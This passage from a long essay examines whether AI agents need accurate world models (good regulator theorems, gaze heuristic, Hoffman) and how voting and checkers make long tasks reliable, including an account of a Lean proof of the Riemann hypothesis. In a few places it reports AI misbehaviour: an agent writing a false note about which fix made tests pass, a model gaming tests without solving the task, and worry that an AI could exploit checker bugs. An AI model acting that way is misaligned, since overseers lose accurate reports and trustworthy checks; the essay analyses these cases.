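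The two scores measure different things, so a 4 for comprehension may be easier to get than a 4 for capability. That could explain why every model's score drops from comprehension to capability, but not why the drop is so much smaller for some models than for others. The best models do seem better at turning what they identify into usable advice, but they are less good at making that advice safe. On a separate safety scale, where 5 is the safest, no model averaged more than 3.1. Within the Claude and Gemini families, Iranmanesh and colleagues found that models with more usable advice were hardly any safer to follow. Safety did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1-Sol, mostly because the advice carried less risk of physical harm. Avoiding trouble with families, employers or neighbours contributed much less to the rise. For example, a model may state that a woman's employer controls her visa and still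 suggest a complaint that would get her punished.

### What a false explanation shows

A model's method can work even if the model describes it incorrectly. Haiku wrongly claims to add by carrying, but the method it actually uses works. A correct explanation doesn't show that a model's method works either, since GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme but failed to follow it. People have to look at the results to find out whether a method works.

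A false explanation makes it harder to predict when the method will fail. Someone who believed Haiku's account would test it on sums with a lot of carrying. They should also test sums where the estimate is likely to be too rough, but the account gives them no reason to. In the sense of understanding used here, a model like this may understand a good deal about addition but little about how it adds, because it can't describe what would change if one of its two paths failed.

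People can sometimes check a model's explanation even if nobody can read its internal states. Chen and colleagues did this by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changed. But someone must first suspect that the hint affected the answer, and the explanation may lead them to suspect something else.

A wrong report can also turn into a wrong representation. Suppose an agent is repairing a program and changes both how the program handles dates and how it saves files. The second change makes the tests pass, but the agent writes in its notes that the dates were the problem. The false explanation does no harm at first, because the program works. A week later the agent reads the note, decides that the change to the saving code was unnecessary, and removes it, so the tests fail again.

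## How accurate an agent's model of the world must be

The taxi model that learned from shortest routes did its job with a patchy map, and some robots have worked without one. In the early 1980s, a typical research robot built a detailed internal description of a room and planned a path through it before moving. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought most of this work was unnecessary. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty drinks cans. It ran many simple behaviours at once, each connecting its sensors fairly directly to its motors. One steered it away from obstacles, so it had no map to update when someone moved a desk, and another closed its hand when something came between its fingers.

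Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at something doesn't need to store a description of it. He objected to descriptions that match the world object by object and to explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed "partial models of the world". Critics took him to be rejecting all representations, a criticism he called "invalid" in a reply quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his ideas that shares its title with his paper. His view is therefore close to premise 2, that the representations guiding a method need only be good enough for the goal. Neither his view nor the premise specifies how good that is, or how much better the representations must get when an agent has many goals instead of one.

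### Catching a ball

*Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) argues that a baseball fielder catches a high ball by using a simple rule called the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder looks at it, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. The paper quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins's remark that such a person "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations", and offers the heuristic as a simpler explanation.

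The rule works because the angle depends on the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If that ratio stays the same while the height falls to zero, the distance must also fall to zero, so the ball and the fielder meet. The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed, the strength of gravity or the wind.

A fielder needs a slightly different rule while the ball is still rising. If he is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the angle increases at a constant rate. If the tangent increases faster and faster, the ball is going over his head and he should back up. If its increase slows down, he should run in. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes this rule and another for balls hit to one side, and points out that neither requires the fielder to predict where the ball will be.

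People may not actually catch balls this way. In *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025), 11 people chased a simulated football in virtual reality, with gravity sometimes 10 per cent stronger or weaker than normal. Someone who predicts the landing place from experience of normal gravity should run a different path from someone who only watches the ball's image. People's paths fitted the prediction model better. But the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it had landed, which may have encouraged them to predict more than fielders usually do.

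Premise 2 requires only that the rule works, since a robot could follow it whether or not people do. But the rule serves only one goal. Postma, Smith and colleagues point out in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017) that it doesn't cover whether the fielder can reach the ball at all. It also couldn't help him warn a spectator who is about to be hit, because he would need some idea of where the ball will land.

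### The good regulator theorem

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argued that anything that controls a system well has to model it. This seemed to prove that Brooks's approach could not work well, but the paper's theorem is much weaker than its title, which people still repeat as a slogan.

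Suppose a gardener wants to keep the water level in a pond steady, and the level depends on both the weather and how the gardener sets a tap. Conant and Ashby count regulation as best when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, meaning it is as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way.

For the proof, suppose that on dry days the gardener sometimes runs the tap and sometimes doesn't. If the two responses lead to different levels, the gardener could make the level more predictable by using one response more often, so the original method wasn't the best. If they lead to the same level, the gardener can drop one without affecting the level. This leaves a rule with one response for each kind of weather, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the weather.

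Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators may do equally well without being models, and call those "unnecessarily complex". The bigger problem is that their definition of a model requires only one response for each state, which can be the same response for every state. A gardener who always leaves the tap running keeps the pond full in any weather, because the extra water runs off. By their definition this is perfect regulation, and the rule "leave the tap running" is a model, though it contains no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models* before proving a stronger theorem.

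Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the old theorem by changing what counts as a model. They prove that if an agent can keep things within some acceptable range, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings. A belief here is a set of conditions that the surroundings might be in, and the agent's beliefs change consistently as its sensors receive new information. But a belief can be trivial. For example, an observer could say that the running tap has one belief about the weather, which never changes and rules nothing out. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and use it to explain why simple robots seem to manage without models. They also stress that the beliefs come partly from the observer, and that another observer might assign different ones. Their theorem covers every good regulator, so we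 can't use it to work out which ones need a detailed model.

### How little one goal requires

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an agent has to know about its world to pursue a single goal perfectly. If someone who knows nothing about a world learns which action the best possible agent takes in each state, then for a very broad class of goals, they gain information about it equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions.

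In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying which action to take in each state requires about 46 bits, or 2.3 per state. A full description of how this world behaves requires 1,900 probabilities, because each of the 100 combinations of a state and an action can lead to any of 20 states, and the last probability in each set of 20 follows from the other 19. Forty-six bits are too few to record even whether each of those probabilities is high or low. An agent can therefore be perfect at one goal and contain almost nothing that deserves to be called a world model. This fits the ball-catcher well, and it is the best mathematical support for premise 2 for agents with only one goal.

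### How many goals reveal a model

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must contain if it can achieve many different goals. Suppose a robot works in a building with a door that sticks. The building has a finite number of possible states, and the robot can always see the current one. At each step the robot chooses one of at least two actions, and the building moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the robot can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, including P, the probability that the door opens when the robot pushes it.

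The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also be met by completing either of two sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The failure rate, d, compares the robot with the best possible agent. If the best agent could achieve a goal 90 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that this bound holds for every goal up to depth n, though the proof needs only a few of them.

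Each of those goals requires the robot to turn left or right and then push the door 25 times. It succeeds if it turns left and the door opens more than r times, or if it turns right and the door opens r times or fewer. Its first move is therefore a bet on whether the door will open more than r times.

Suppose the door opens 60 per cent of the time. A perfect robot bets on "more than r" when r is 14 or less, and on "r or fewer" when r is 15 or more. Someone who knows nothing about the door can work out how often it opens without pushing it or looking inside the robot. They set the robot this goal for each value of r, see that it switches at 15, and divide 15 by 25 to get 0.6.

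An imperfect robot can choose the worse bet only when the two bets are nearly equal. If the better bet wins with probability q, the worse one wins with probability 1 − q. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot can choose the worse bet only if 1 − q is at least 0.8q, so q must be at most about 0.56. In this example q is 0.59 when r is 14 and 0.58 when r is 15. Both values are above that limit, so the imperfect robot has to switch at the same point as the perfect one.

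Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate obtained from such choices differs from the true P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

Each push takes two sub-goals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result. The first move takes another, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. Without the failure rate, the formula is ordinary statistics and gives the typical difference between a probability and the frequency someone would observe over that many pushes. A higher failure rate increases the possible error.

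Here are some values for a failure rate of 0.2.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Largest error | Error as a multiple of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.007 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 5,001 | 0.0007 | 0.7 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper makes the largest possible error ten times smaller, even for an unreliable robot. With a failure rate of 0.9 and goals of depth 5,001, the robot's error for a door that opens half the time is at most about 0.03. An agent that achieves very long goals even occasionally must therefore have an accurate model, at least of common events.

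For rare events, the allowed error can be larger than the probability itself. Suppose the door has a one in a thousand chance of falling off its hinges when the robot pushes it. At depth 51 the allowed error is about seven times that probability, so the robot might act as if this could never happen, or as if it were eight times as likely as it is. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10 per cent of the true value would require goals about 250,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since an agent can usually do well without knowing about things that hardly ever happen. But the theorem is only about how often the robot fails, so it treats a door that falls on someone the same as one that stays shut, even though the first is much worse.

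### What the theorem leaves out

A second theorem in the same work shows that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action doesn't need such a world model. If it wants a door to open at the next step and can push one of two, it pushes the one more likely to open. It makes the same choice whether the doors open 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent of the time, so nobody can work out the probabilities from what it does.

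The ball-catcher is only an apparent exception, because the gaze heuristic turns a goal several seconds away into an immediate one, which is to keep the angle constant. The fielder doesn't have to know that a constant angle leads to a catch, because that fact is built into the rule. An agent can do a lot with rules like this if evolution, practice or a designer has already found one for each of its goals. It has a problem when given a new long-term goal for which nobody has found a rule.

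People probably never want a door to open at most 15 times out of 25, so a robot could be good at everything they ask for and bad at these bets. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about the robot's model of the world. Richens and colleagues argue that many other sets of goals would probably work as well. They also tested agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the researchers could still recover fairly accurate probabilities from their behavior. The average error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests. This is encouraging, but 20 states are very few compared with a real building.

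The theorem has a more important gap for agents that learn by trial and error. The robot has to bet with its first move, before it can try the door. If it could push the door a hundred times first, it could start out knowing nothing about the door and learn a good estimate before it bet, so its designers wouldn't have to give it one. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to do some of their learning as they go in worlds too complicated to model in advance. The theorem is therefore about agents that succeed at the first attempt, and we can infer little from it about what an agent needs to begin with if early failures are acceptable.

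They also note that the proof covers only agents that can see the whole state of their world, and that it shows a model exists in the agent's choices but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

### Chance, hidden information and partial models

Later work has removed some of the theorem's assumptions. The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that agents that may choose at random must also contain a model if their failure rate is below one half. The threshold is one half because a robot that knows nothing can place its bet by flipping a coin. It wins half the time, and no agent can win more than all the time, so its failure rate on these goals is never above one half. For agents that may choose at random, the guarantee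 on the model's accuracy is looser. For a door that opens half the time, a failure rate of 0.2 and goals of depth 51, the largest error is about 0.21 instead of 0.11. At depth 5,001, it is about 0.015 instead of 0.011.

Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. This matters a lot in practice because all real robots and language models have this limitation. A language model, for example, can't see the office where its user works.

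Another criticism is that no real agent meets the theorem's main condition for very deep goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that choose using only the goal and the current state. Unless such an agent is perfect, then for any limit below 100 per cent, some deep enough goal will push its failure rate above that limit. For example, if an agent is 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to succeed at a step, it will succeed less than 1 per cent as often on a goal that requires that step 500 times in a row.

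Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time, such as the door opening when the robot pushes it. They test the agent only on goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. If the agent does well, its estimate for that transition must be close to the true probability. For a door that opens half the time, a failure rate of 0.01 on goals of depth 51 means the estimate can be off by at most about 0.012, roughly an eighth of what the earlier theorem allows. With a failure rate of 0.2, the allowed error stays above 0.08 however deep the goals are. Because the tester must already know the true probability, the test can show where an agent's model is right but can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar world works.

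The agent's model may be completely wrong outside the transitions that pass the test, and this may not matter. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent shopping online, whose success often depends on a few steps such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. The agent can have false beliefs about the rest of the website if it never has to rely on them.

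In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove something similar for agents that carry out short instructions in ordinary language. To do this reliably, an agent must be able to predict the results of the actions it needs, but not of every action in every situation. They also had a simulated robot arm stack blocks, using a language model to predict what would happen. The arm did better when it considered only actions likely to work, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, than when it tried to predict everything. So an incomplete model can be more useful than a complete one when the complete one contains many mistakes.

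These results support premise 2 better than the original theorem might suggest. An agent can have a rough or false picture of most of its surroundings and still succeed, if the picture is accurate where its plans depend on it. But nobody knows in advance which parts a new goal will depend on. If someone asks the shopping agent to return a product instead of buying one, the task may depend on a part of the website that the agent has wrong.

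### Coping with a changed world

So far the goals have changed and the building has stayed the same. An agent that works in several buildings must also work out which one it is in from what it has seen, a problem Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Suppose two buildings have identical corridors on the third floor, but the stairs are to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot can't tell from the corridor alone which way to go. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both buildings, its memory in the corridor must usually differ between the two.

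The memory doesn't have to contain much. A single note, "stairs on the left", would be enough, and the robot can forget any difference between the buildings that never changes what it should do. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the memory also holds enough to predict how well the robot's actions would serve a wide range of further goals, someone could use it to work out approximately how the building responds to those actions. When an agent condenses its history into notes, a summary that leaves out which building the robot is in may read well and still send it the wrong way.

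Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with enough deliberate changes to its world must know what causes what. Suppose an agent in Semmelweis's clinic decides whether a doctor should wash before examining a patient, and it can smell the doctor's hands. Hands that have touched a corpse usually carry both bacteria and a smell, so deciding by smell works well. Then the hospital switches to a perfumed soap that removes the smell but leaves the bacteria. An agent that relies on smell will make dangerous mistakes. If someone tells it about the soap, an agent that knows that bacteria cause both the infection and the smell can work out that smell no longer shows whether hands carry bacteria.

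The theorem covers a large set of changes like the perfumed soap, each of which directly alters one part of the situation, and random mixtures of these changes. If an agent makes the best decision after every one, someone could work out from its decisions what causes what, and how strongly, among the things that affect its success. If its decisions are nearly the best, someone could still work out an approximately correct causal model, though weak causes may be missing from it. When the decisions fall only slightly short of the best, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model gives an agent what it needs to make good decisions after these changes.

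The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows which change has happened and that its decision doesn't affect anything else in the situation. The agent must also cope with a very large set of changes, since one that only ever meets one new soap could learn a single exception. The theorem holds for almost all situations. Yamin and colleagues note that others have since extended it to agents whose actions affect their surroundings.

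Richens and colleagues point out in their later work that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed surroundings than to pursue new goals in the same surroundings. An agent may know exactly how often smell and bacteria appear together after each of its actions, and use this to achieve any goal, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the cause only when someone changes one of them separately.

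### Useful perception and true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has argued that evolution gives animals useful perceptions, not true ones. In *The Case Against Reality* (2019), he compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file isn't. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages the user would otherwise have to deal with.

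Hoffman's argument relies on cases in which more of something isn't always better. Suppose an animal dies if it has too little water or too much, and can see only two colours. If the colours show whether a pool holds more or less than a medium amount, the animal learns something true but can't use it to choose, because both very full and nearly empty pools are deadly. If one colour instead means a good amount and the other a bad amount, it can find a good pool. Animals that see the second way will leave more offspring, though they can't tell too much water from too little. Hoffman and his colleagues have also proved, under assumptions that critics dispute, that animals with perceptions tuned to survival usually outcompete those with true perceptions.

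This is the argument for premise 2 in an extreme form, and it works because the animal has only one goal. If the animal sometimes wants to drink from a pool and sometimes to swim across it, different amounts of water are good for each. It would then need a separate set of colours for each purpose, or one set that shows how much water there is. In 2022 the psychologist Marlene Berke and colleagues at Yale tested this idea by simulating evolution. When perception had to serve many unrelated goals and couldn't adjust to the current one, it evolved towards showing the world as it was. For example, a person may want a stick for firewood one day and as a weapon the next, and seeing its real size and shape helps with both.

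Richens and colleagues support this reply in a different way. They suggest that simple either-or choices about where to go could have led animals to develop world models, if a wrong choice was likely to kill them. An animal that dies after one mistake can't learn by trial and error, so it has to choose well the first time. They offer this as a possible explanation and have no evidence that it happened.

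Hoffman can still answer that the theorems begin with a given list of states, such as "door open" and "door shut". They prove that the agent must know how one state leads to another, but not that the list describes what the world is really made of. A computer user may know exactly what will happen when she drags an icon to the bin without knowing anything about circuits. That is probably enough for competence, because she can do what she wants with her files. The flexible-goals reply is strong against the claim that a capable agent can have false expectations about what its actions will do, but much weaker against Hoffman's larger claim that objects as we see them don't exist.

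### Whether an encoded model is understanding

An agent can contain an accurate model in the sense of these theorems without understanding anything. Suppose someone built a version of Block's table for the robot, with a separate entry for each goal giving the right first move. An investigator could combine the table's entries for different bets to work out that the door opens 60 per cent of the time, but the table itself has no estimate that it applies from one bet to the next.

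As with Block's conversations, nobody could build such a table for a wide range of goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so even the number of digits needed to write that number down grows exponentially. A single estimate of P would be enough to decide all of the robot's bets about the door. It would be surprising if a robot that bet well on many doors and many goals had nothing like such an estimate inside it. But the theorems don't rule out a messier arrangement, and the language models that add by combining dozens of rules of thumb suggest that training can produce one.

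If the robot does use such estimates, it can answer some what-if questions, such as what would probably happen if it pushed the door or went to another room instead. It may still have no idea why the door sticks. If someone oils the hinges, its old estimate is wrong, and it has to try the door again to get a new one. In the working sense of understanding, it understands little more than what its own actions do in a building that stays the same.

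A causal model comes much closer to understanding, because an agent with one can work out in advance what oil or perfumed soap would change. The agent may be unable to put this into words, but so is the old mechanic who can predict what each adjustment to an engine will do. An agent that could achieve new, long goals in changed surroundings at the first attempt would therefore have to understand a good deal about what those goals depended on, even if its designers trained it only to act. They could require less of it by letting it push the door a few times before it has to bet.

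## How checking and repetition make up for unreliable steps

A robot that may try a door before it bets can start out knowing less about the door. Premise 3 is a similar claim about carrying out a task, that checking and repetition can make the whole task reliable even when individual steps fail. Long tasks badly need such methods. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

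These figures are based on the assumptions that a single error ruins the task and that one error doesn't make another more likely. In many tasks, though, errors can be fixed. A cook who forgets the salt, for example, can add it later. In other tasks one error can lead to more, as when an agent writes a false note and keeps relying on it.

### Voting

The simplest fix is to do each step several times and take the most common answer. If each of three independent tries is right 90 per cent of the time, all three are right 72.9 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 24.3 per cent, so the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If each try is right 99 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.97 per cent of the time, and the chance of getting 100 steps all right rises from 37 per cent with single tries to 97 per cent.

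Voting over repeated tries works only if the tries fail independently. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time may have a one in ten chance of error on any question, or it may always get the same tenth of the questions wrong because it has false beliefs about them. Voting removes most of the random errors but not those caused by a false belief, because every try shares that belief. The agent that looked for tea in *Pokémon Blue* had probably learned about the tea in training, so three copies of it would probably have made the same mistake.

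Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60 per cent, a majority vote over three answers is right only 35 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over 101 answers about 2 per cent. But if the wrong answers are all different, 40 per cent is enough, because the right answer will still get the most votes.

### A million steps without an error

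*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how voting got a small language model through the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The leading models of mid-2025 could rarely manage more than five or six discs when they wrote out the whole solution themselves.

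The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini. The copy received a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated the request until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next copy. The system made every move correctly.

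The mathematics explains why such a small lead was enough. If each try is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt at a move is correct, is 0.999. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves is practically zero. With a required lead of two votes it is about 35 per cent, and with a lead of three about 99.9 per cent. Adding one vote to the required lead makes a wrong result about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger.

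Errors weren't fully independent in practice. Some moves were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign that the model had become confused, so the software discarded them without trying to extract a move. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

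The experiment is strong evidence for premise 3, but only for tasks that someone can split up like this. The model didn't have to find the strategy, because the researchers put it in every input, though they note that models usually suggest the same strategy when asked. A short ordinary program could solve the puzzle without any errors. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to test models' ability to carry out clear instructions separately from their ability to have insights. They also tried having models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

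It is harder to see how to split the task of writing up a doctor's visit into steps. Copies of a model could vote on every sentence and get each one right, but the notes could still leave out the patient's penicillin allergy because no step covered allergies.

### What a checker adds

Voting can't find a right answer that is rarer than some wrong one, but a checker can. Suppose only 1 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and a checker accepts all of these. If it also accepts 0.1 per cent of the wrong attempts, then out of 100,000 attempts it accepts 1,000 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so about 91 per cent of what it accepts is right. If it instead accepts 5 per cent of the wrong attempts, it lets through 4,950 of them, and only about 17 per cent of what it accepts is right.

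The same checker becomes less useful as the problem gets harder:

| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 5% of bad attempts | The same, if it passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% |

A model that rarely succeeds therefore needs a checker that almost never passes bad work. Wrongly rejecting good work matters less, because it mainly means the model needs more attempts.

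Even these figures are optimistic if the model learns which attempts the checker accepts. It may then produce work that passes for the wrong reasons, like the model that made the tests pass without solving the programming task. The checker would be wrong much more often than its error rate on ordinary bad attempts suggests.

### Evolving a program

A checker that gives scores can do more than one that only accepts or rejects. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 as a successor to FunSearch, uses scores to improve programs gradually. People supply a starting program and a second program that runs and scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the best candidates so far and asks for a change. It then runs the changed program and, if the score is good, adds it to the collection from which it draws later examples. It also keeps some variety in the collection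 so that the search doesn't get stuck improving one mediocre idea.

In one case AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The program found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Larger matrices can be cut into blocks and multiplied in the same way, so the saving repeats at every level. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the formulas, regardless of how they were found.

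Scoring helps so much because it rewards partial progress. Suppose a solution requires ten improvements, and the model finds each one in 1 per cent of its tries. If the score rises after every improvement, the whole search takes about 1,000 tries. If the score stays at zero until the model gets all ten in a single try, the search takes about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, tries. The Tukanoans' way of preparing cassava may also have developed through small improvements, but a family's health changes slowly and for many other reasons, while AlphaEvolve can often score a program within minutes.

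The search can work even if the language model doesn't understand why a change helps, though a model with some knowledge of programming will suggest far better changes than random editing would. People still have to know what to score. If they reward only speed, the search may produce a fast program that gives wrong answers.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has better checkers than almost any other field, and it needs them because one wrong step can spoil a long proof. Mathematicians have traditionally checked one another's work, but Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, say that mistakes are common in published papers and that mathematicians judge an argument partly by whether it "smells" right. Formal proofs remove the need for such judgments. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*,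 explains that in a formal proof every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer usually has to do the checking.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code without an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

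The people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own machines. They also confirmed that the code proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib and that several independently written checkers accept every step. One of these checked the full proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

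The checkers are programs too, so they can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that earlier in the year, people using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel, the small component that has to approve every proof, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid writing the proof. Breitner has never seen one do so without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche also accepted Alpöge's proof. Using several checkers is a kind of voting, and it works well here because different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages and are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

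Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. That may be right for this problem, but many new results have needed much less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which took one prompt each.

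### What a checked proof shows about whoever found it

Lean would accept a valid proof that someone had typed by accident, so the certificate shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true but doesn't show what Claude or Alpöge understands. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to meet more and more theorems whose proofs don't come from the reasoning people use to discover and understand them. They worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give readers little idea of why the result holds or where else the method might work. They also observe that developers often make AI more reliable by adding independent tests around it rather than by improving its understanding, which is a practical example of premise 3.

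But there are far too many possible 17-million-line proofs to find a correct one by chance, as with Block's table of conversations, so Claude and Alpöge must have used real patterns in mathematics to decide what to try. How much understanding this took is less clear. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Zador also says mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. If the comparison is right, Claude may have needed a good sense of which steps were promising but no view of the whole proof. Zador isn't a mathematician, though, and generated the analysis automatically.

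A better test would be to ask Claude what-if questions about the proof, such as which part fails if one of the assumptions is weaker, why the method works for this function, and which functions it would fail on. The proof covers a whole family of related functions, so its method isn't tied to one case, but Claude could have produced a general method without knowing where it stops working.

Human understanding of the proof certainly lags behind the checking. Torres reports Alpöge as saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims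 that it doesn't prove, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. A version of the proof with about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It is less than half a per cent of the original length, so most of the first version was probably not essential to the argument.

People can also come to understand a proof after a machine has found it. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Aaronson says Dana Moshkovitz, an expert on the problem, studied the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, and now probably understands it as well as anyone. Within weeks she was giving talks about it.

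### Papers their authors can't explain

Many results will never get that much attention from experts. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, why anyone wanted it solved, or the field. Such authors probably couldn't explain their result or say what to work on next.

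The committee also feared getting too many papers. The conferences of 2025 and 2026 received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665. The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* add that the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and that reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

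The committee wants people to leave the conference knowing more, and an author who can't answer questions does little to help with that, even if the theorem is true and the proof is good. This concern is relevant to premise 3 because it implies that people with little understanding can now produce the kind of work that used to demonstrate understanding.

The video is a weaker test than an oral exam. An author can use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask what happens if an assumption changes. A video will probably expose authors who know almost nothing about their papers, but not those who have studied a good script.

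### Which goals have good checkers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and fears that this includes improving AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus denies that the result means anything like artificial general intelligence has arrived. Both could be right, depending on how many of the things people want done are easy to test.

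A test works best when someone can define success exactly and when failed attempts use few resources and do no harm. Formal proofs, puzzles and matrix formulas meet both conditions. Ordinary software comes close, but its tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. An engineer can try a thousand bridge designs in a simulation, which works well as a test as long as it includes whatever could make the bridge collapse.

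Notes are harder to check, and AI judges have struggled to notice missing facts even when given the full transcript. Advice is even harder to check. A woman whose employer controls her visa can't try ten different complaints and keep the one that works, and she may not learn for months whether the first was a mistake. In such cases the method does eventually get tested in practice, as the navy's lime juice was, but the result may come too late or be hard to interpret.

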